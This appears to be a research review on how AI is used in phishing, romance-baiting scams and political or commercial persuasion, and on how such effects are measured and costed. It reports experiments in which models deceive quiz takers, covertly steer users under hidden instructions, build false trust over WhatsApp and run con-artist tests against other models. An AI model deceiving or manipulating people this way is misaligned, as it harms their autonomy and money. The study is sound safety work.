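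Spam filters could also change the results. The researchers wanted to measure people's reactions, so they dropped or reworded spam that email services blocked during testing. Ordinary spam would therefore probably do worse than 12% in practice, and the AI emails might do worse too if email services used AI to screen them. When asked how suspicious the emails looked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails it saw, but 18 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

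### Who wrote the human messages

A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, shows how much the result depends on the human comparison. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. They used freely downloadable models to write the personalised emails for about three cents each.

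| Kind of email | Emails delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard email written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Standard email written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a phishing researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, which is a share of emails sent. The other three rates are shares of emails delivered, so the table puts all four on that basis.)

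The personalised AI emails were two and a half times as effective as the standard human email, but less than half as effective as the researcher's emails. The researcher worked from the same kind of public information as the AI and spent only seven minutes on each person. Allowing for the small sample of 100 emails, the researcher's true click rate was probably between 17% and 34%. But one person wrote all of those emails, so the range doesn't account for differences between writers.

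Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but part of that increase comes from differences between the employees who received each kind of email. Only employees with information about them online could get a personalised email. Most of the standard emails went to employees without any, who clicked less often, perhaps because some of their accounts were inactive. The researchers also sent standard emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who had information online. About 7% of them clicked when AI had written the email and about 5% when a person had. Among comparable employees, therefore, personalisation by AI multiplied the click rate by roughly one and a half to two.

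A Brigham Young University study, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version August 2026), compared AI with beginners. GPT-4 and 99 students wrote text messages for 25 people, using the same short instructions. The students, who were studying cybersecurity or taking a course on deception, had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each for extra credit. The researchers discarded about a third of the students' messages, for example because they were incomplete or didn't ask the reader to click a link.

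Each of the 25 people ranked 12 printed messages, half written by GPT-4 and half by students, and marked a cutoff above which they would intend to click. They put 28.0% of the GPT-4 messages and 21.3% of the students' messages above the cutoff. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 16 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish that either group of messages was more convincing. The GPT-4 messages were 41% longer on average, and the estimated difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for length and topic. Participants correctly identified who had written a message 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

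News coverage made the result sound firmer. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people are more likely to fall for scams written by AI, and that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. In the paper, GPT-4 outperformed the students with 12 of the 25 participants and tied them with 6, so it matched or outperformed them in 72% of cases. If ties are also counted for the students, they matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 of the 25.

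Putting the three studies together, the apparent advantage of AI ranges from 42 points to less than zero.

| Study | Human comparison | Human result | AI result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | 12% | 54% | 42 points |
| Heiding and colleagues | One expert email for the whole group | 54% | 54% | 0 points |
| Francia and colleagues | Students with 15 minutes for up to four messages | 21% | 28% | 7 points |
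| Czybik and colleagues | Standard email from earlier training | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Czybik and colleagues | Individual emails from one phishing researcher | 24% | 10% | −14 points |

Comparing AI with weak human writers inflates its apparent benefit, but whether the writers are too weak depends on which criminals the study is about. Professional fraudsters can presumably write better than students in a hurry, so the Brigham Young result is little evidence of how much AI would help them. The students are a closer match for beginners, though beginners can also copy scam messages that already work.

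Comparing AI users with a specialist can also mislead. A beginner who would have reached 4% but reaches 10% with AI has gained a lot, even though a specialist would have reached 24%. The specialist also needs seven minutes for every email, which limits how many people they can target.

The choice of human writers also makes it hard to track progress over time. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with 112 people, found that up to 44% clicked on AI-written emails and up to 79% on emails written by people using psychological techniques, according to Czybik and colleagues. The later experiment by Heiding and colleagues found 54% for both. The AI result rose by 10 points, but the human result fell by 25, which better models can't explain. Unless the fall was chance, the emails or the participants must have differed too.

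### A week of conversation with a stranger

A phishing email can succeed if its target is careless for a moment, but some frauds depend on trust that takes weeks to build. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court someone by text message and then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

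Researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders partly through charities and survivor networks, so they may not be typical of the industry.

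The paper estimates that 87% of the labour is text conversations, in which workers contact victims and win their trust. The other 13% is taking the money, laundering it, management and technical work. The estimate shows how much of the work AI might be able to do, but it comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar and measures the share of staff, not costs or profits. Insiders said the senior specialists who take over at the end were too important to replace with AI.

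All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model.

To test whether AI could build trust, the researchers had volunteers chat with two strangers over WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each stranger. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

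Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall. If the two partners were equally trusted, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Some participants briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

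The installation rates work out to about 10 people for the AI and 4 for the human. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of this evidence depends on how many installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who did what the human asked also did what the AI asked, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The evidence that people trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more willing to do what it asked.

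Two features of the design might have favoured the AI. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the paper acknowledges that they lacked the months of practice real scammers have. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some participants may simply have preferred. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have separated the appeal of the app from the influence of the partner.

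Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, for reasons the paper describes as unrelated to the study. Counting them as people who didn't install anything lowers the rates to about 31% and 13%. The daily minimum also kept participants talking when a real target might have stopped replying, so the experiment can't measure how well an AI holds a stranger's attention in the first few messages.

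An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and kept the conversations platonic, with no links, pictures or calls. They monitored the chats with automatic alerts, read them twice a day, and had rules for stopping the study and referring people for help. Afterwards they told participants the truth and let them delete their data. The paper reports that no one was harmed, though one participant said they couldn't believe their new friend wasn't real.

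The researchers also tested three automatic filters offered by AI companies on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats. None of the filters correctly identified any of the chats, though one caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams. The romance-baiting chats stopped before anyone took the victim's money, so each message looked like ordinary friendliness, and a filter that reads messages one at a time had almost nothing to detect.

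### When the victim is also a model

Experiments with people are slow, and researchers have to protect the participants. Simulations avoid both problems by having a model play the victim. In November 2026, Squire, of the security company F-Secure, simulated the delivery-fee scam described in the previous section. The simulated buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per simulated payment.

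The ten models differed widely, and the differences depended partly on which of four buyer characters they played, from trusting to wary. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of conversations that ended in payment.

| Model playing both sides | Most trusting buyer | Wariest buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 97% | 10% |
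| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure of 61% depends partly on Squire's mix of buyers, in which each character appeared in a quarter of the conversations. About 17% of conversations would have ended in payment if every buyer had been the wariest character, and about 76% if none had. Nobody knows what mix would represent the people who use online marketplaces.

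The buyers also behaved in ways that people wouldn't. Squire instructed them to want the item and to be willing to pay for delivery, and told them that they were in a simulation. In 35 conversations, buyers played by Meta's Muse Spark treated safety warnings as attempts to hijack their instructions. A person might also ignore such a warning, but for a different reason. In at least one of these conversations, the seller told the buyer not to send money, and the buyer dismissed the warning and paid.

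The 2.5-cent figure is the cost of getting one model to write that it has paid another, so it doesn't measure the cost of defrauding a person. The average conversation cost about 1.5 cents. If conversations with real people cost the same and only 1 in 100 people paid, each payment would cost about $1.50 in model use. A real scammer would also need a marketplace account that the site didn't close and a way to receive the money, and the simulation included neither. Still, the low cost shows that paying for the conversation would hardly limit this kind of fraud. OpenAI's MakeMePay, a persuasion test that also pairs two models, is similarly weak evidence of how people behave.

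### What the substitutes leave out

Researchers can't ethically defraud people of their savings to measure how often fraud succeeds. No one lost money in any of these studies, so each one measures something other than financial losses.

| What the researchers counted | Where | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saying one would click | Francia and colleagues | What people do when they are busy and no researcher is present |
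| Clicking a link | Heiding and colleagues; Czybik and colleagues | Whether people go on to give a password or money |
| Trusting a chat partner | *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Whether they would do anything the partner asked |
| Installing a harmless app | *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | The hesitation people feel when their own money is at stake |
| A payment by a simulated buyer | Squire | Any decision by a person |

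The measures that protect participants can also change how they behave. The German university had to tell its staff that phishing tests were coming, which probably made them more careful. Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more willing to open and trust what arrived. These notices could partly explain why 54% of the volunteers clicked on AI-written emails, compared with 10% of the university staff, though the models, emails and recipients also differed. Neither figure is a good estimate of what share of the public would click.

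Comparing AI and human messages within one experiment is more reliable, since the same precautions apply to every group. But the comparison holds only for the outcome the researchers counted. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%, and applied the same rate to AI and human emails.

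That assumption could be wrong in a way that reverses the result. In the invented example below, the AI email gets twice as many clicks, but many come from curious people who notice the fraud on the next page.

| Invented results per 10,000 people | Human email | AI email |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of clickers who lose money | 6% | 2% |
| People who lose money | 30 | 20 |

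Researchers who measured only clicks would conclude that AI had doubled the success rate, even though a third fewer people would lose money. Measuring only clicks could also understate AI's effect, if an AI that won more clicks was also better at keeping up the deception afterwards.

Counting victims would still leave out how much each of them lost. Someone caught by the delivery-fee scam loses up to $70, while *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small rise in the success of romance-baiting could therefore cost victims more money than a large rise in the success of marketplace scams.

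## Manipulation: measuring changes in belief and behaviour

Unlike fraud, persuasion is legal, and advertisers, campaigners and doctors do it every day. Before evaluators can measure manipulation, they have to say what separates it from ordinary persuasion.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (February 2025) tracked "persuasion", which covered convincing people to change their beliefs or to act, without separating honest from dishonest methods. An honest argument that changes someone's mind therefore counts as much as a dishonest one.

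Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues define manipulation by its method. Like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they distinguish it from rational persuasion because it bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They consider it harmful even when it fails. They contrast this with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which they say bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

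Suppose a chatbot invents a health scare to sell someone a supplement, but the person isn't convinced. Akbulut and colleagues would still call this manipulation. The EU rule would apply only if significant harm was likely, and a persuasion test would show no effect. If the chatbot instead made the sale with accurate evidence, only the persuasion test would count it.

Researchers can more easily detect whether people changed their minds than whether their reasoning was bypassed, so most trials measure all persuasion, manipulative or not. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", and they count manipulative tactics separately.

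### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided imaginary money between two investment funds, or chose between two health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In some chats, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

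The table, calculated from the published counts, separates people who initially opposed the promoted option from those who were neutral or leaned towards it. A view counts as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their starting position to full commitment.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
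| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, but this ranking partly reflects how well the cards worked on each subject. For strengthened views, the odds ratio for the manipulative model compared with the cards was 4.76 on investments and 1.04 on health. Yet a larger share of people strengthened their view after talking to that model about health (59%) than about investments (49%). The ratios differ so much because the health cards worked far better than the investment cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group,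 may have been more appealing.

An AI grader also checked the policy chats for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. Tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The increase made little difference to how many people switched sides, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. That association may not be causal, because a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

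From these results, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. But they graded only the policy chats. On health, the share of people who switched sides was 14 percentage points higher when the model had instructions to manipulate, so the tactics may have mattered more there.

Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. The tests pooled the conditions within each country, so they can't show whether participants in India respond differently to AI or are simply more willing to do things like sign a petition.

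### From a short message to a champion debater

The cards are only one possible comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message by the same model moved it by about 7, so the conversation added only about 3 points to what a written message achieved.

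*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

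| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its lead and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it makes, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. The limits also changed other things, such as message length, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that limiting speed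 and length together removed the lead.

Like most of the fraud experiments, these compared AI alone with people alone. They show how much a campaign might gain by replacing its staff with AI. The gain is about twice as large when AI replaces ordinary online workers as when it replaces coached debaters.

Some comparisons between AI and human persuaders also change other conditions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots were more persuasive than a human advocate, but the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds while the chatbots held a conversation. This design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a longer exchange in which people can reply. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports conflicting results across studies that compared AI with people, and attributes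 much of the variation to context.

### Lies, errors and personal data

A quiz with right answers can measure deception without a settled definition of manipulation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten questions while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers when they answered correctly.

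People working alone got 70% of the answers right. Those with a truthful persuader got 78% right if the persuader was human and 82% if it was Claude. Those with a deceptive persuader got 62% and 55% right, respectively. Claude's lies lowered accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as people's lies did. People went along with Claude's wrong answers 46% of the time, but this figure overstates the effect of the deception, because people working alone chose the wrong answer 30% of the time.

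Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people stopped believing its false claims. People who had apparently caught it arguing for a wrong answer followed its later advice less often. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only at deception, though Liu and colleagues had to use the human results from the earlier experiment for this comparison.

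Political opinions rarely have a right answer, but researchers can check the claims used to support them. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence, but this instruction also made some of them less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. They are a borderline case under Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because the listener ends up misinformed but the model may not have needed the falsehoods to persuade.

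Many people worry that AI will use personal data to tailor its arguments. Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents demographic information about the participants. In debates where AI and humans weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this result as an 81% increase in odds, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is 1.81. The 95% interval for the odds is equivalent to a range of 56% to 72%.

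The earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4's advantage without the personal information was smaller and not statistically significant. Getting a significant result only with the information doesn't prove that the information made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation directly in their much larger 2025 study and found that it added only 0.43 points on average, with no personalisation method adding more than one point.

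### From opinions to actions

People who say they agree with a cause may not act on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

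The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it ranked last of eight strategies for winning signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of tactics. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 strategies in the second).

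With so few conditions, those estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The study gives evaluators good reason to measure actions directly, but it doesn't establish that opinions and actions are unrelated. The estimated relationship may be weak partly because AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and won signatures mainly from those who did. An opinion survey would largely miss the effect of a campaign that only gets existing supporters to act.

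In another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p. The three-to-one ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the difference of about 15p is more certain. The fundraisers and Claude could only type, so the result doesn't show how AI would compare with a fundraiser at the door.

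It was also harder to get Google DeepMind's participants to act than to change their minds. In the policy studies, about 15% of those who talked to the model offered part of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month after the conversation. Five to ten months after the experiments with debaters, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

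How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A false belief about a vaccine may do little damage if it disappears before the next appointment. But a payment or a vote stands even if the person later changes their mind, so a persuader may need to convince them for only ten minutes. A campaign could also renew the fading effect by contacting people again, though this may not work if they learn to distrust it, as the quiz takers did.

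### When the target is another model

Developers also have one model try to persuade another, much as in the simulated delivery-fee scam. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist asks another model, which has $100 to spend, for a donation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model in the comparison. But when ranked by the amount of money collected, GPT-4.5 fell behind deep research, an OpenAI agent, because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only a few dollars.

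In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword without the second model realising that it's a target. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world persuasion also depends on how people distribute and personalise messages and how often others see them. TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a page that tracks MakeMeSay scores, also warns that persuading models might be qualitatively different from persuading people.

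There is little evidence on whether these scores predict effects on people. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o at MakeMeSay, and it also changed people's opinions more in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, by 10.5 points compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But one pair of models is far too little to validate a test.

Other results suggest caution about using models as targets in place of people. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies to people and 64.5% of replies to simulated users when the model was instructed to manipulate. *AREG*, a benchmark in which models try to get money out of each other, found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a model's skill at persuading and its skill at resisting. A newer target model could therefore be easier or harder to persuade, which would change the scores even with the same persuader.

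Model-to-model tests are better suited to measuring whether a model will try to persuade, since this depends mainly on the model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Refusing extreme topics doesn't stop models from arguing about ordinary political ones. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots from four companies argued about immigration and the minimum wage every time the researchers asked.

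### Getting people to listen

Sceptics argue that AI persuasion will have little effect outside experiments because few people will hold long political conversations with AI. Nearly all the trials described so far paid people to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose what to talk about.

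The researchers built a chatbot app and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. The models were DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

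Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would be equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation to a shift of 21.

Only 60% of the group with the hidden instructions had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But missed exposure explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the intended argument, the effect doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of 0.36. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212.

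Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when many of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered a chance to bring up the subject within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect of the hidden arguments was 0.14, although these people may differ from the others in other respects. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as AI's effect did in the experiments with debaters, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 within months.

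The hidden persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully might have changed more minds, but it would also have been easier to notice.

The experiment is good evidence about a company that secretly steers its own assistant, but a fraudster or campaigner can send the first message instead of waiting for a topic to come up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some use software that lets volunteers hold two-way conversations.

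Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% of them are willing to talk for 14 minutes, the median in the first experiment with debaters. Those 10,000 conversations would take volunteers more than 2,300 hours. If the volunteers had time for only 500 of them, and each conversation raised the chance of support by 10 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 50 supporters. A model that was no more persuasive but could talk to everyone who replied would gain about 1,000. (The next section deals with the cost.)

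Cheap AI conversation lets a campaign answer every reply it gets, but it doesn't make more people reply. Phone companies and messaging services may block the first message, and people may stop answering strangers if they get too many of these messages. So the sceptics are probably right that studies that pay people to converse overstate the effect on the public. AI could still greatly increase the number of people a persuader can influence, especially if the persuader is a scammer, who needs only a few people to respond.

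### People hidden by the average

An average can hide the people most at risk from manipulation, just as it can hide the few people whom AI turns into capable fraudsters. If a chatbot moved one person in a hundred by 50 points on a 100-point scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average shift would be half a point, and a trial with 1,000 people per group would probably miss it.

Researchers can look for such people in subgroups. In the experiments with debaters, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot, but chance could easily explain the difference. Neither result is much evidence about people who are lonely, confused or dependent on a chatbot for company. OpenAI says the real influence operations it has detected often involve repeated exposure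 or emotional reliance, which a paid ten-minute conversation does not reproduce.

Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable people, companionship and romance to future research. To study vulnerable people directly, researchers would have to recruit them because they are easy to manipulate and then try to manipulate them, and an ethics board would have good reason to refuse. Researchers could more safely offer such people help in resisting manipulation and measure whether it works, but that wouldn't show how much harm a model could do to people who didn't get that help.

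## How lower cost and higher volume are counted

A model can increase the harm from a crime without raising its success rate, because more attempts at the same rate mean more victims. Most of the trials described so far gave participants a fixed task or sent each target one message, so they couldn't detect this kind of increase. To estimate it, researchers need to know how much an attempt costs and what stops criminals from making more.

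### When an attempt pays

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* gives an attacker's expected payoff as p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V the value of the target and C the cost of the attack. For a criminal who wants money, an attempt is worth making if this payoff is above zero.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition to calculate what share of attacks defenders have to block. Attacks stop being profitable once that share exceeds 1 − (cost ÷ benefit). If an attack costs a tenth of what a successful one brings in, defenders have to block more than 90%. If the cost falls to a hundredth, they have to block more than 99%, so the share they can let through falls to a tenth of what it was, even if the attacks are no better.

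An earlier version of Heiding and colleagues' phishing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), breaks these terms down further. The expected revenue from one person is the money the criminal could get, times the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to payment. The cost is the hours spent times the hourly wage, plus the cost of computing. The experiment measured only the chance of a click, so a model that wrote emails no better than a person would have shown no effect, even if it cut the hours to almost zero.

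The condition doesn't predict how many people will act on it. Most people wouldn't commit fraud however well it paid, and spies and propagandists may accept a financial loss.

### Why scammers avoid most of their possible victims

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how the cost of labour limits whom scammers pursue. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time. Many of them will eventually see through the story or refuse to pay, and the scammer loses the time spent on them. Herley argues that pursuing someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they will pay, times the gain, exceeds the chance that they won't, times the cost of the wasted effort. If 1 person in 100 would pay, pursuing everybody makes sense only when a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs.

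Scammers can't tell in advance who will pay. Herley argues that they make the first email, often about a fortune in Nigeria, implausible to put sceptics off. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also many more people who take up the scammer's time without paying.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had data on which emails scammers send, but none on which ones succeed. The Nigerian story may just be an easy, familiar format that beginners copy without much success. This is a good objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but it doesn't affect the more general argument that scammers have to be selective because conversations take effort.

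Herley also calculated how selective scammers should be. In one example, a scammer shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't can tell which is which 90% of the time. The first two rows below use Herley's figures, and the third applies the same formula with the cost of a wasted conversation cut to one eleventh.

| Share of people who would pay | Gain from a success, relative to the cost of a failure | Victims per 10,000 people | Others pursued in vain |
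|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 818 | 1,638 |
| 1% | 9 times | 34 | 129 |
| 1% | 99 times | 82 | 1,802 |

When only a tenth as many people would pay, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, because the scammer also gives up on most of the remaining prospects. Between the second and third rows, cheaper conversation more than doubles the number of victims, while the share of those pursued who pay falls from 21% to 4%.

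### What cheap conversation changes

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, made this argument soon after ChatGPT appeared. They thought experiments on whether people click on AI-written emails did not measure the main risk. In their view, the work of persuading people who have already replied limits scams, and a language model can do that work in thousands of conversations at once. They also argued that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for the traditional scam story (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). If so, AI would raise both the number of conversations a scammer can hold and the share of people who would pay.

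How much a scammer saves by using AI depends on whom it replaces. In an undated online comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour was still more profitable for phone scams than AI voice models, but he expected this to change. Criminals can also keep their workers and give them AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes pilot projects in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, which raises the number of victims per worker, although a person still runs every conversation.

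Cheap labour may also change which computer systems are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with 10 million, but attacking it costs more than a thousandth as much. Obscure software has therefore had some protection, even when badly defended, because attacking it was unprofitable. That protection disappears if models make it cheap enough to find flaws and build attacks.

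Attackers have also had to choose between sending the same attack to millions of people and tailoring one to a single rich target, because tailoring took skilled labour. Carlini and colleagues expect models to make tailored attacks possible on a large scale. They also point out that an unreliable model is less of a problem for criminals than for most businesses. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses about 10% of the value.

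In 2025, Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were worse than experts at finding flaws, so they expected models to give the most sophisticated attackers little help. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI models have done original security research in AISI's Zero Energy test, but the argument about small targets doesn't depend on it.

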